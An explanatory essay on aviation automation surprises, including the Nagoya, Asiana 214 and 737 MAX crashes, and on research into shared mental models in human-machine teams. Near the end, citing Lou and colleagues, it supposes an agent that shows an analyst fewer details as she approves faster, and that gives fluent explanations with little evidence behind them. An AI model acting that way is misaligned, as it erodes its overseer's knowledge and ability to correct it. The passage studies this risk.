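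None of these studies varied the training and the interface separately, so they can't show what share of surprises each one causes. In 2000, Mumaw presented Boeing's position that better training was needed first because new cockpit designs would take longer to arrive. That makes sense for aircraft already in service. But for a rule like the hidden capture altitude, training can do little more than warn pilots that the result is uncertain and have them watch the altimeter whenever they change the dial during a capture.

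## Automation surprises in accidents and everyday airline flying

Pilots who misjudged the automation in the simulator broke an altitude limit or lost some time. Similar misjudgements contributed to four airline crashes between 1994 and 2019 that killed 613 people. The crashes involved three types of aircraft, and what the pilots failed to predict differed by type.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was descending towards Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that he had moved the go lever by mistake (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5*, 1996). The lever selects go-around mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs away. Engine thrust rose, and the aircraft drifted above its path to the runway.

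The captain noticed that go-around mode was active and told the first officer to disengage it. One of the pilots then engaged the autopilots, probably expecting them to bring the aircraft back down to the path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began a climb.

The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to lower the nose, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* describes how the autopilot responded to the lack of climb by tilting the stabiliser, the tail's larger surface, to bring the nose up. The harder he held the nose down, the further the stabiliser moved against him. The trim wheels beside the thrust levers turned as the stabiliser moved, but no warning alerted the pilots to the movement.

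The crew disconnected the autopilot about 40 seconds after the captain noticed the mode. By then the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit, and it stayed there. As the aircraft slowed, a stall protection function applied full thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, gave up on landing and tried to climb away, but the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. Seven of the 271 people on board survived.

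The captain knew which mode was active, but neither pilot predicted what pushing the wheel would do in that mode. Until the stabiliser had moved far, they could have redirected the aircraft by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, as the operations manual told them to. But pushing the wheel, as pilots naturally do to lower the nose, did not disconnect the autopilot and made the problem worse.

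### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed what followed.

| What the pilot flying did | What he expected | What the automation did | What the displays showed |
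|---|---|---|---|
| Selected flight level change mode | A faster descent | Started a climb towards 3,000 feet, the altitude already set on the panel | The new mode |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle would still look after the speed | Stopped moving the levers | HOLD |
| Steepened the descent, then raised the nose | The speed would settle at 137 knots | Left the levers at idle | Airspeed falling past 137 knots, eventually to about 103 |

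None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. They recognised at about 200 feet that the aircraft was low and slow, but did not start to climb away until it was below 100 feet, which was too late. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway, and 3 of the 307 people on board died.

Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explained that Boeing added HOLD to give pilots more control. On older models, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle. On the 777, she could move the levers herself, and the autothrottle would stop controlling them. The feature made the autothrottle easier to redirect but harder to predict, because a pilot could now become responsible for the speed without meaning to.

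The autothrottle's behaviour also depended on the flight directors. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that having both off at the same time would have returned speed control to the autothrottle. Asiana's procedure for this kind of approach included turning both off, but the crew never had them off simultaneously. A pilot had little reason to expect that two switches for steering guidance would determine whether the aircraft kept its speed.

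The crew had misjudged when they would have to control the speed themselves instead of relying on the autothrottle. The levers stayed still when the pilot expected them to move, unlike in the 737 takeoff example, where they move unexpectedly. The crew could have redirected the aircraft just by pushing the levers forward, but for most of the descent they did not know they needed to.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

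Boeing gave the 737 MAX a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the stabiliser to push the nose down. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor to detect this, which Indonesian investigators criticised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

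On 29 October 2018, that sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610. Soon after takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the displays showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started pushing the nose down. The pilots were flying by hand and had no reason to expect this, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. No display named it, though they could see the trim wheels turning and feel the column getting heavier. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS.

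The captain raised the nose again with the trim switches on his control column. MCAS paused, then started again about five seconds after he released the switches. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed the nose up less each time, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Two switches between the pilots would have cut off the electric trim and stopped MCAS. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, when the same fault occurred.

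The Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS. The same is often said of the crew in the second MAX crash, but Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before that crash, as the NTSB pointed out. Regulators ordered airlines to pass on instructions for dealing with unwanted trim but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

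On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutoff switches. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the engines were still at takeoff thrust and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn it. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Nothing the Lion Air crew had learned about the aircraft let them predict the next nose-down movement, although after several they might have expected another. The Ethiopian crew had instructions but apparently did not foresee that the remedy would fail at high speed. Investigators disagree about whether the crew could still have redirected the aircraft. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* records that Ethiopia's investigators called the MCAS activation unrecoverable. The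 NTSB replied that a crew following the existing procedures, which included managing the thrust, could have recovered.

### How often pilots are surprised

Most automation surprises cause no harm, so accident reports are a poor guide to how common they are. Researchers have also asked pilots about them, read incident reports and watched ordinary flights.

Sarter and Woods collected accounts of surprises from 737-300 pilots. They later collected accounts from A-320 pilots, and also asked those pilots how they monitored the automation (Sarter and Woods, 1997). Neither set of accounts shows how often surprises happened, because nobody counted the flights without them.

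In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate that surprises occur about three times per pilot per year. The questionnaire set a low threshold by asking pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described an aircraft turning back towards the start of an approach after the crew had entered a new one. He understood why it did this and was surprised for only a fraction of a second.

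The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one every 110 flights. About 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one pilot reported damage.

The Dutch survey prompted a similar one in Brazil, by Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. They asked about mode confusion, which is narrower than surprise, and 145 pilots reported an average of 2.01 cases a year. Less experienced pilots reported more, and the modes that control the aircraft's vertical path caused the most trouble. (Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* credits a survey with the same sample size and much the same result to the researcher Joris Field. It appears to be this one.)

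In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined reports that airline crews had submitted to a voluntary US reporting system. They found 558 reports of events in 2012 that mentioned automation, of which 234 described a surprise. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change their instructions. In 64 per cent of the surprises, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

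The broadest review is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which the FAA published. The working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers included Sarter and Woods. It examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit. Pilots had selected a wrong mode in 7 of the 26 accidents (27 per cent).

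| Source | What they counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Boer and Hurts | Surprises that pilots recalled | 200 Dutch pilots | About 3 per pilot per year |
| Albano and colleagues | Mode confusions that pilots recalled | 145 Brazilian pilots | 2.01 per pilot per year |
| Trippe and Mauro | Reports describing a surprise | 558 reports mentioning automation | 42 per cent |
| PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group | Accidents with a mode selection error | 26 accidents related to managing the flight path | 27 per cent |

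Ranking or averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because the last two rows are shares of events in which something had already gone wrong. An airline cannot use those rows to estimate how many of its flights will include a surprise. The working group chose only accidents within its remit and warned that its percentages were not rates of occurrence. The 27 per cent also does not measure how dangerous a mode error is, since that would require knowing how often crews make the same error and land safely.

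Each method also misses different cases. Investigators have flight recordings but often cannot establish what a pilot intended, especially if the pilot died. Voluntary reports depend on a pilot noticing the event and thinking it worth reporting. In surveys, pilots forget minor surprises, and those with a good story may be more likely to take part. Observation is the best of these methods for estimating how often surprises occur, because observers can also count the flights on which nothing happened. However, observers can detect a wrong mode more easily than a pilot's wrong expectation.

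According to the observers' notes, some crews called out and cross-checked every mode correctly, as their procedures required, and still became confused. Crews that avoided confusion tended to discuss in advance what a mode would do, in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines told the working group that they had put too much emphasis on calling out modes and too little on understanding how those modes affected the flight path.

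### Poor monitoring or poor coordination

Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprises. In one account, the pilot trusts the automation too much and pays too little attention to it, so she loses track of what it is doing. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out a model of this kind in 2010. In another account, which Woods and Sarter helped develop, the crew and the machine fail to coordinate, and the automation's design and feedback contribute to that failure as much as the pilot does.

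De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to test the monitoring model against one by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which pilots keep fitting what they see to what they expect until the mismatch becomes too large. They concluded that the answers favoured the latter on all of the following points:

- Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said that it had not changed their trust in the automation. De Boer and Dekker argued that the monitoring model predicts a considerable loss of trust.
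- The pilot answering had discovered the problem in 89 per cent of cases, with little help from alerts or colleagues.
- Pilots blamed excessive trust or lost awareness less often than a system malfunction, a wrong input or a lack of knowledge.

The survey cannot support that conclusion. The second result is almost inevitable, because pilots can report only the surprises they noticed. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, controllers noticed 63 per cent of the course deviations before the crew did.

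The findings on causes depend on how one reads the pilots' answers. Pilots most often chose "system malfunction", for 63 per cent of surprises, and de Boer and Dekker took this to mean that the pilot had misunderstood a working system. That is plausible, since cockpit equipment is very reliable, but the pilots did not report it themselves. The percentages also have different denominators. De Boer and Dekker give excessive trust as 12 per cent, which is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots ticked, but it is 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. They give lack of knowledge as 19 per cent, so if that figure is also a share of surprises, the two causes were about equally common.

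Incident reports can support or weaken the case for crew error, depending on which event the analyst starts from. Trippe and Mauro could trace the origin of 213 surprises, and pilots' actions set off 66 per cent of them. In 72 per cent of those cases, the pilot was responding to an instruction from air traffic control or to an equipment problem. Only about 39 of the 213 surprises, or 18 per cent, began with a pilot's mistake that nothing outside had prompted.

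The accidents are more informative. Suppose each crew had paid perfect attention, but with the same training, displays and controls.

At San Francisco, watching the airspeed would almost certainly have saved the aircraft. The airspeed was on the display, and any pilot who saw it falling would have known to add thrust. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's statement of probable cause put the crew's handling and monitoring first and listed the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. However, the crew weren't watching the speed because they thought the autothrottle was controlling it. The airline argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even after a pilot had put it in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB: Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014).

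Attention alone might not have been enough at Nagoya. The captain had already noticed the mode. A more attentive crew might have seen the trim wheels turning, but they would also have needed to know that pushing the control wheel was making them turn. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that the Japanese investigators blamed the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew and their training.

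The monitoring account is weakest for Lion Air. Those pilots noticed every nose-down movement and responded to most. They could have treated the movements as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure, but they also had several other warnings to deal with, and the trim kept stopping when they used their switches. The Indonesian investigators did not treat the design as the only cause either. They listed nine contributing factors, as Molloy (2019) recounts in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

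Poor monitoring can therefore explain why a crew failed to catch a wrong expectation in time, most clearly at San Francisco, but not where the expectation came from. In the other crashes, a crew that monitored better would still have had much of the problem to solve.

### What regulators changed

Four months after the Nagoya accident, the NTSB (1994) urged the FAA to make sure that the autopilots on this family of Airbus aircraft would disconnect in any mode when a pilot pushed or pulled hard enough on the controls. The accident also prompted the FAA (1996) to study how crews and automation worked together across the airliner fleet.

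Binding design rules took longer. In 2006, the FAA amended its rule on autopilots and related systems for the first time since 1964, in step with European regulators. Under the new rule, an autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by force, which was the problem at Nagoya. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes the accompanying guidance, which covers displays and controls. When an armed mode becomes active, for instance, the display should briefly draw attention to the change, perhaps by flashing or putting a box around the code.

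Rosenkrans cites research at Boeing in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes even though a green box appeared around each one, so the box may not help much. The 2013 working group recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes in later designs.

After the Asiana crash, the NTSB issued 27 nonbinding recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA. Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB's investigators thought more manual flying would help pilots cope with changes during an approach. The FAA had already encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and it added new training requirements.

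After the MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had revised MCAS. According to Boeing, the new version operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column. Pilots also receive training on it. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew.

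## Shared mental models in teams of people and machines

After these accidents, manufacturers had to disclose more about their automation and pilots had to train on it. Both measures improve the pilot's mental model of the machine. In a crew of people, though, the captain can predict the first officer, and the first officer also knows what the captain is likely to do and need. Psychologists have studied this mutual understanding since 1990, mostly in all-human teams. Much of the case for treating a machine as a team member rests on their theory.

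### How teams coordinate without talking

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas worked with military teams and noticed that the best ones often coordinated without speaking. In 1990 they proposed that the members of these teams had *shared mental models*, meaning understandings of the task and of each other that were similar or compatible enough for them to anticipate one another.

In a three-person crew flying a camera drone, a navigator plans the route, a pilot flies, and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. If the next target requires a lower altitude, a photographer who understands the pilot's job sends him the altitude early, because she knows that he cannot see her camera settings and needs a minute to descend. He expects her message and leaves time for the descent. If neither understood the other's job, the drone would arrive too high and have to circle back.

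The pilot could have asked, but questions take time and attention. The theory therefore predicts that shared models matter most when work is urgent or unfamiliar and people have little chance to talk.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out four models in 1993, which Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarise. For the drone crew, they might include the following knowledge:

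- **Equipment:** the camera cannot take a sharp picture above a certain altitude.
- **Task:** if weather closes one target, the crew goes on to the next and returns later.
- **Team interaction:** the navigator sends the route to the pilot, who then agrees an altitude with the photographer.
- **Team:** this particular pilot tends to forget speed limits when he is busy.

Researchers usually combine the first two as *taskwork* and the last two as *teamwork*.

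Teammates' mental models do not have to be identical. The pilot does not need to know how to focus the camera, as long as he knows that the photographer can and what she needs from him. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what *transactive memory*, and mostly study it separately from shared mental models.

### Measuring how well two models match

Researchers most commonly measure shared mental models by choosing a set of concepts that matter to the task, asking each team member how closely every pair of concepts is related, and comparing the members' answers. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes this procedure in a study of 96 pairs of students who played a combat flight game. Each player rated pairs drawn from eight concepts on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related), and the researchers correlated the two partners' ratings.

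The example below uses four of those eight concepts, which make six pairs. The players, Ana and Ben, and their ratings are invented. Each player's ratings average 4.

| Pair of concepts | Ana | Ben | Ana minus 4 | Ben minus 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy / destroy your target | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Find the enemy / protect your teammate | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Find the enemy / avoid enemy fire | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
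| Destroy your target / protect your teammate | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Destroy your target / avoid enemy fire | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Protect your teammate / avoid enemy fire | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The products add up to 4. To get the correlation, we divide this by the square root of the two players' summed squared differences multiplied together. Those sums are 16 for Ana and 14 for Ben:

*r* = 4 / √(16 × 14) = 0.27

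A correlation of 1 would mean their ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Ana and Ben's correlation is closer to 0, mostly because of the fourth row. Ben thinks the way to protect a teammate is to shoot down whoever is attacking. Ana treats attacking and protecting as separate jobs, so if an enemy gets behind Ben, she may break off her attack and fly alongside him when he expects her to open fire.

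Suppose they discuss this before the next mission, Ana persuades Ben, and he changes his 6 to a 2. Their correlation rises to 0.89.

But Ana may be wrong. Researchers measure *accuracy* by comparing a member's ratings with an expert's. If the expert's ratings matched Ben's original ones exactly, the conversation that made the pair more similar also lowered Ben's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.48. Ana and Ben can now predict each other well, but both will use the wrong tactic. Lim and Klein similarly warn that team members who share a mistaken view of their priorities may work together smoothly towards a secondary goal.

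Researchers usually choose the concepts, so the method can miss a disagreement about something that is not on the list. In other techniques, people put the concepts in order or say which ones cause which. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* cites three earlier comparisons in which techniques supposedly measuring much the same thing agreed poorly.

### What the evidence from human teams supports

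*The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known test, in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts about the task and about teamwork. Teams with more similar models of either kind coordinated, cooperated and communicated better, and teams that did these things better also performed better. After accounting for these team processes, the researchers found no significant direct link between similarity and performance, which fits the theory that similar models help by improving coordination.

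The effects were probably small. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list one study of 56 teams that used the same kind of network analysis, almost certainly this one. In that study, shared mental models had correlations of .17 with team process and .14 with performance.

Pooled results are stronger. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a larger review by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus that also appeared in 2010, combined 65 studies of what team members know and how they share it. After correction for measurement error, team performance had a correlation of .30 with the similarity of members' mental models and .34 with their accuracy. If teams were divided into halves by similarity, a correlation of .30 would mean that about 60 per cent of the more similar half performed above the median, compared with 40 per cent of the less similar half.

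*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the earlier review with nearly twice as many studies and put the figure at .39 for similarity and accuracy combined. The two reviews share many studies, so their results are only partly independent.

Most of these studies measured team members' mental models without trying to change them. A correlation could therefore arise because success brings members' views together, or because able people both learn the task correctly and perform it well. Lim and Klein's study addresses part of this problem. They followed 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces, to which the army had randomly assigned recruits. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated 91 pairs of statements about taskwork and 91 about teamwork. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. The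 similarity of members' mental models in both areas predicted the scores, and so did accuracy. The assessment could not have influenced the earlier ratings, but some teams might still have had more capable members.

The three army captains who supplied the "accurate" expert ratings in that study did not fully agree with one another. Their average similarity was 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork.

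*Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005), another field study, was less encouraging. It compared the models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared model had a significant linear relationship with either outcome, but the effect of one kind depended on the other. Airport records reflect much besides teamwork, which may have hidden a modest effect, but they are closer to what an employer cares about than a score in a game.

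The size of the effect also depends on the team. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, reviewed 107 studies and found correlations from .22 to .42 across different kinds of team. They argue that shared knowledge matters more when a team has few other ways to coordinate, such as a clear leader or members who can see each other working. For example, the correlation was .41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders. Extrapolating from this argument and these figures, which concern teams of people, shared models might be especially useful with a machine that cannot pick up on a glance or a worried tone.

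### What a machine would need to know

A pilot who learns how an autopilot works has a model of the machine. For the understanding to be mutual, the machine would also need some model of the pilot.

An autopilot can hold an altitude perfectly without any information about the photographer, but software that replaced the pilot in the drone crew would have to anticipate what she needs to know. To tell her about a change of altitude before she asks, it would need information about her job, including the fact that altitude affects her camera. It would also have to keep track of what she already knows, to avoid sending the same message twice, and estimate when she will need the information. If she replied that she had switched lenses, it would have to revise that estimate.

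In their 2004 article on making automation a team player, Klein and colleagues wrote that machines were still far from meeting these needs. Few agents could interpret the signals people use to coordinate, such as a pause or a sudden change of pace, and none could tell what an operator knew or was trying to do. People also have trouble modelling machines. We often predict what a colleague will do by imagining what we would do in her place, but Klein and colleagues warned that this usually fails with a machine. The pilots who entered a target altitude and waited for the aircraft to climb may have made this mistake.

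Testing whether a person and a machine share a model has been difficult because most machines cannot rate pairs of concepts. Researchers have instead relied mainly on comparing the people's models with each other, asking people how well they and the machine seem to understand one another, or recording what the team does. Nancy Cooke, who led the best-known experiments on mixed teams, prefers the last method for theoretical reasons. She argues that a team's thinking takes place in the interaction between its members, so researchers should study their communication instead of adding up what each member knows.

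A current language model can fill in the rating form, but its answers would be evidence of a shared mental model only if they predicted what it did during the task. The same is true of people, but decades of studies have linked people's ratings to their performance, though only loosely.

### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

Cooke's group at Arizona State University used a simulation of the drone task described above. The navigator supplied the route and its restrictions, the pilot controlled the aircraft and agreed on an altitude and speed with the photographer, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. Everyone communicated by typed messages. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot for the task using ACT-R, a software framework that simulates human memory and reasoning. The synthetic pilot had to fly the aircraft and also read and write messages to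 coordinate with the human navigator and photographer, who each had information it needed.

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared three types of team, with ten teams of each type. Each team flew five 40-minute missions.

| Who was the pilot | Overall mission performance | Efficiency in photographing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pilot | About the same as with a newly trained person | Lowest |
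| Newly trained participant | About the same as with the synthetic pilot | Higher than with the synthetic pilot |
| Experimenter skilled in coordination | Highest | Highest |

The experimenter followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right time. Including this condition was a good decision because it showed that the synthetic pilot had only reached the overall standard of people who had just learned the job. The first two rows alone might suggest that it had reached a human standard. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

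The efficiency result shows that teams with the synthetic pilot lost time at the targets. All three members had to exchange the right information in the right order at each one, so a late message delayed everyone.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) studied those messages in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*. They distinguished *pushing* information (offering it before anyone asks) from *pulling* it (asking for it). For example, a photographer pushes by writing "I need 3,000 feet for the next target", and a pilot pulls by writing "What altitude do you need?" Teams with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human teams. Across the teams, more pushing was associated with better performance and better handling of unexpected obstacles.

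Teams with the synthetic pilot pushed and pulled less information. This suggests that the whole team had become passive, since we might expect members who are sent less information to request more of it. The researchers found evidence of this passivity when they analysed the flow of messages over time. Teams with the synthetic pilot settled into rigid patterns of communication, while teams of three newly trained people were much less stable. Teams with the skilled experimenter fell between the two and performed best. The synthetic pilot's behaviour apparently spread to the other members, who adjusted how they communicated to suit it.

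The rigid crews were in one sense the most predictable, but this helped them little because the task kept changing while their messages followed a fixed pattern. A teammate can be easy to predict and still fail to provide what others need.

The synthetic pilot's limited language could account for some of these results. People had to word their messages in ways it could process, which would discourage them from chatting or volunteering extra details. A system built on a current language model would remove much of that obstacle, but it would still have to determine what information each teammate lacked and when to send it.

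People's expectations also had an effect. In an earlier experiment, *Human Teaming Changes Driven by Expectations of a Synthetic Teammate* (2014), Demir and Cooke told some crews that their pilot was synthetic when it was a person. These crews communicated differently from crews that knew the truth, and coordinated more rigidly. Beliefs about the pilot may therefore explain some of the passivity in the later experiment, but they cannot explain all of it, since the synthetic pilot itself offered little.

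### Newer agents and less settled agreement

Schelble and colleagues measured mental models more directly in *Let's Think Together!* (2022). Teams of three people, two people and an agent, or one person and two agents managed emergencies in a simulated town. Shared understanding developed similarly in all the teams, growing over repeated rounds with the help of communication. Stating goals explicitly and communicating about actions particularly helped the mixed teams, but their members' mental models were less consistently similar than those in all-human teams. People also felt they shared less understanding with agents than with other people, and they trusted agents less when they were the only human on the team.

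These findings are partly about perception. A person may feel poorly understood by an agent whose messages arrive exactly when she needs them, or well understood by an agent that is merely polite. To tell these cases apart, a designer would need to measure both how well understood the person feels and whether the agent's messages arrive when she needs them.

By 2025, researchers could run such studies with general-purpose language models in ordinary workplaces. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, randomly assigning them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. AI also helped technical and commercial staff propose solutions that went beyond their own specialisms. This is strong evidence that AI can supply some of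 what a colleague contributes. It is much weaker evidence about mutual prediction, because a person using a chat assistant on a written proposal can read each reply before deciding what to do next, whereas the drone crew had to act while the aircraft kept moving.

Prediction becomes a problem again when agents work through long tasks on their own. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, ask how working with such an agent affects a team's shared awareness. They start from *team situation awareness*, a theory in which members perceive the relevant facts, understand what those facts mean and project what will happen next in compatible ways. The theory assumes that members who keep comparing their understanding will gradually correct any differences.

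Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a market report, and they agree on a plan at nine o'clock. Lou and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty that could undo this agreement:

- **Its course of action.** By ten o'clock the agent may have found that a database is unavailable and replaced half the plan with new steps.
- **What it produces.** Its explanation of the change may read well but have little evidence behind it, and fluent writing makes this hard to notice.
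- **What governs its behaviour.** By next week, the supplier may have updated the model or the agent may have stored new information about the analyst, so the same request may lead to different behaviour.

The agent also forms a model of the analyst, which can make matters worse. If she approves a plan quickly, the agent might infer that she does not want details and show her fewer next time. She then has less to object to and approves even faster. Each adjustment is reasonable, and the collaboration may seem to be improving, but she knows less and less about the work. Lou and colleagues warn of this general pattern, in which repeated updates increase a difference they should correct, and people lose oversight while believing that they share the agent's view.

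Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment showing how often this happens, but they do identify a weakness in measuring a shared model only once, as Lim and Klein did. Two soldiers who agree about their equipment in week ten will probably still agree in week thirteen. If an agent's behaviour can change from one day to the next, researchers would need to keep checking whether the person's predictions about it came true.

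### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Charles Billings and David Woods argued in the 1990s that people and machines are not equally skilled at coordination, and that this will always make mixed teams difficult to design. Either of two people can notice and correct a misunderstanding between them, but a person working with a machine usually has to do both.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged the asymmetry but allowed that researchers might reduce it. Their comparison of future agents with a young child or a novice can be read as practical advice about how much to delegate, though readers often take it as a dismissal. We let novices join teams, but we give them limited work, check it, and avoid relying on them to notice when something is going wrong.

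The synthetic pilot's human teammates adapted to it much more than it adapted to them, which fits Billings and Woods's claim. But one system from the 2010s cannot show that this will always be true. Current language models have narrowed the gap, at least in conversation. It is less clear whether they have narrowed it as much in noticing when a busy colleague needs something she has not asked for.

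Other critics object to the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), argues that designers who try to build a teammate end up imitating people instead of building powerful tools that people control. He also worries that the word blurs responsibility. Software cannot share the blame for a mistake the way a human teammate can, and a company might benefit if people forgot this.

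The main argument for keeping the team model is that it draws attention to the right problems. The US National Academies (2022), in *Human-AI Teaming*, supported treating people and AI as a team because this leads designers to think about how the roles of people and AI depend on each other and how the two communicate. The report also recommended that people generally have authority over the AI. Designers who think of a machine as a tool tend to focus on whether it does its own job well, and the Airbus at Nagoya did exactly what its mode required. Someone who had asked how a good co-pilot would respond to a captain pushing against the controls might have spotted the problem before the accident.

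Shneiderman wants people to be able to see and control what their tools are doing, and Klein and colleagues want agents that are observable and directable, so one machine could meet most of both sets of demands. The two positions differ more over whether the machine should act without being asked, for example by sending the photographer an altitude she has not requested.

The label makes the research hard to combine. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed experiments on "human-AI teams". They read 252 papers and excluded 111 that used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the team further. Of the 57 papers with experiments, four involved no AI, and the other 53 covered five types of team. In one type, a person and a facial recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people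 worked with an AI on aerial reconnaissance photography. Hughes and Habli doubt that a finding from one type will necessarily apply to another.

Some findings do not depend on what we call the machine, because they come from comparing what people achieved under different working arrangements. Crews with the synthetic pilot would have been just as slow at their targets if the researchers had called it flight software, provided the crews had behaved the same way. The Procter & Gamble result would also stand if the paper's title had said "tool".

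Findings about trust and perceived understanding are more sensitive to the label, because people expect things of a "teammate" that they may not expect of a program. Demir and Cooke's deception shows that these expectations can also change behaviour. The label matters most when someone applies a result from human teams to teams with machines. The correlation of .30 between similar mental models and performance comes from people who rated the same concepts and could adjust to each other, so calling an autopilot a teammate is no reason to expect the same correlation for a pilot and an autopilot.

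## How machines show what they are doing and will do next

The synthetic pilot slowed its crew down because it gave them too little information. An ordinary autopilot can do far more damage in the same way. In what researchers call *silent compensation*, the autopilot corrects for a growing fault, but nothing draws the pilots' attention to the correction. The aircraft seems to fly normally until the autopilot reaches its limit, and the pilots then have to take over and deal with a fault they did not know about.

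### An autopilot and a quarter-inch of ice

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120, was descending through cloud towards Detroit on autopilot while ice formed on its wings. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes wind tunnel tests under similar conditions that produced a layer of ice no more than a quarter of an inch thick, as rough as sandpaper and hard to see. Even this thin layer reduced lift and increased drag.

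The air traffic controller told the crew to slow to 150 knots and turn left. The flight recorders show what happened next.

| Time | Aircraft | Autopilot | What the crew could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes before the autopilot disconnected | Ice began to degrade its performance | Kept flying the descents and turns | Very little |
| 14 seconds before | Left bank passed 20 degrees and kept steepening | Turned the control wheel right to stop the roll | The wheel moving right during a left turn |
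| 3 seconds before | Speed fell to 147 knots | Held the wheel to the right | The low speed indicator, which the captain mentioned |
| Disconnection | Left bank passed 45 degrees | Switched itself off, as designed | Chimes, a spoken "autopilot" warning and a stall warning |
| Less than 2 seconds after | Left bank reached about 140 degrees | Off | The aircraft rolling onto its back |
| 5 seconds after | Diving | Off | A spoken "bank angle" warning |

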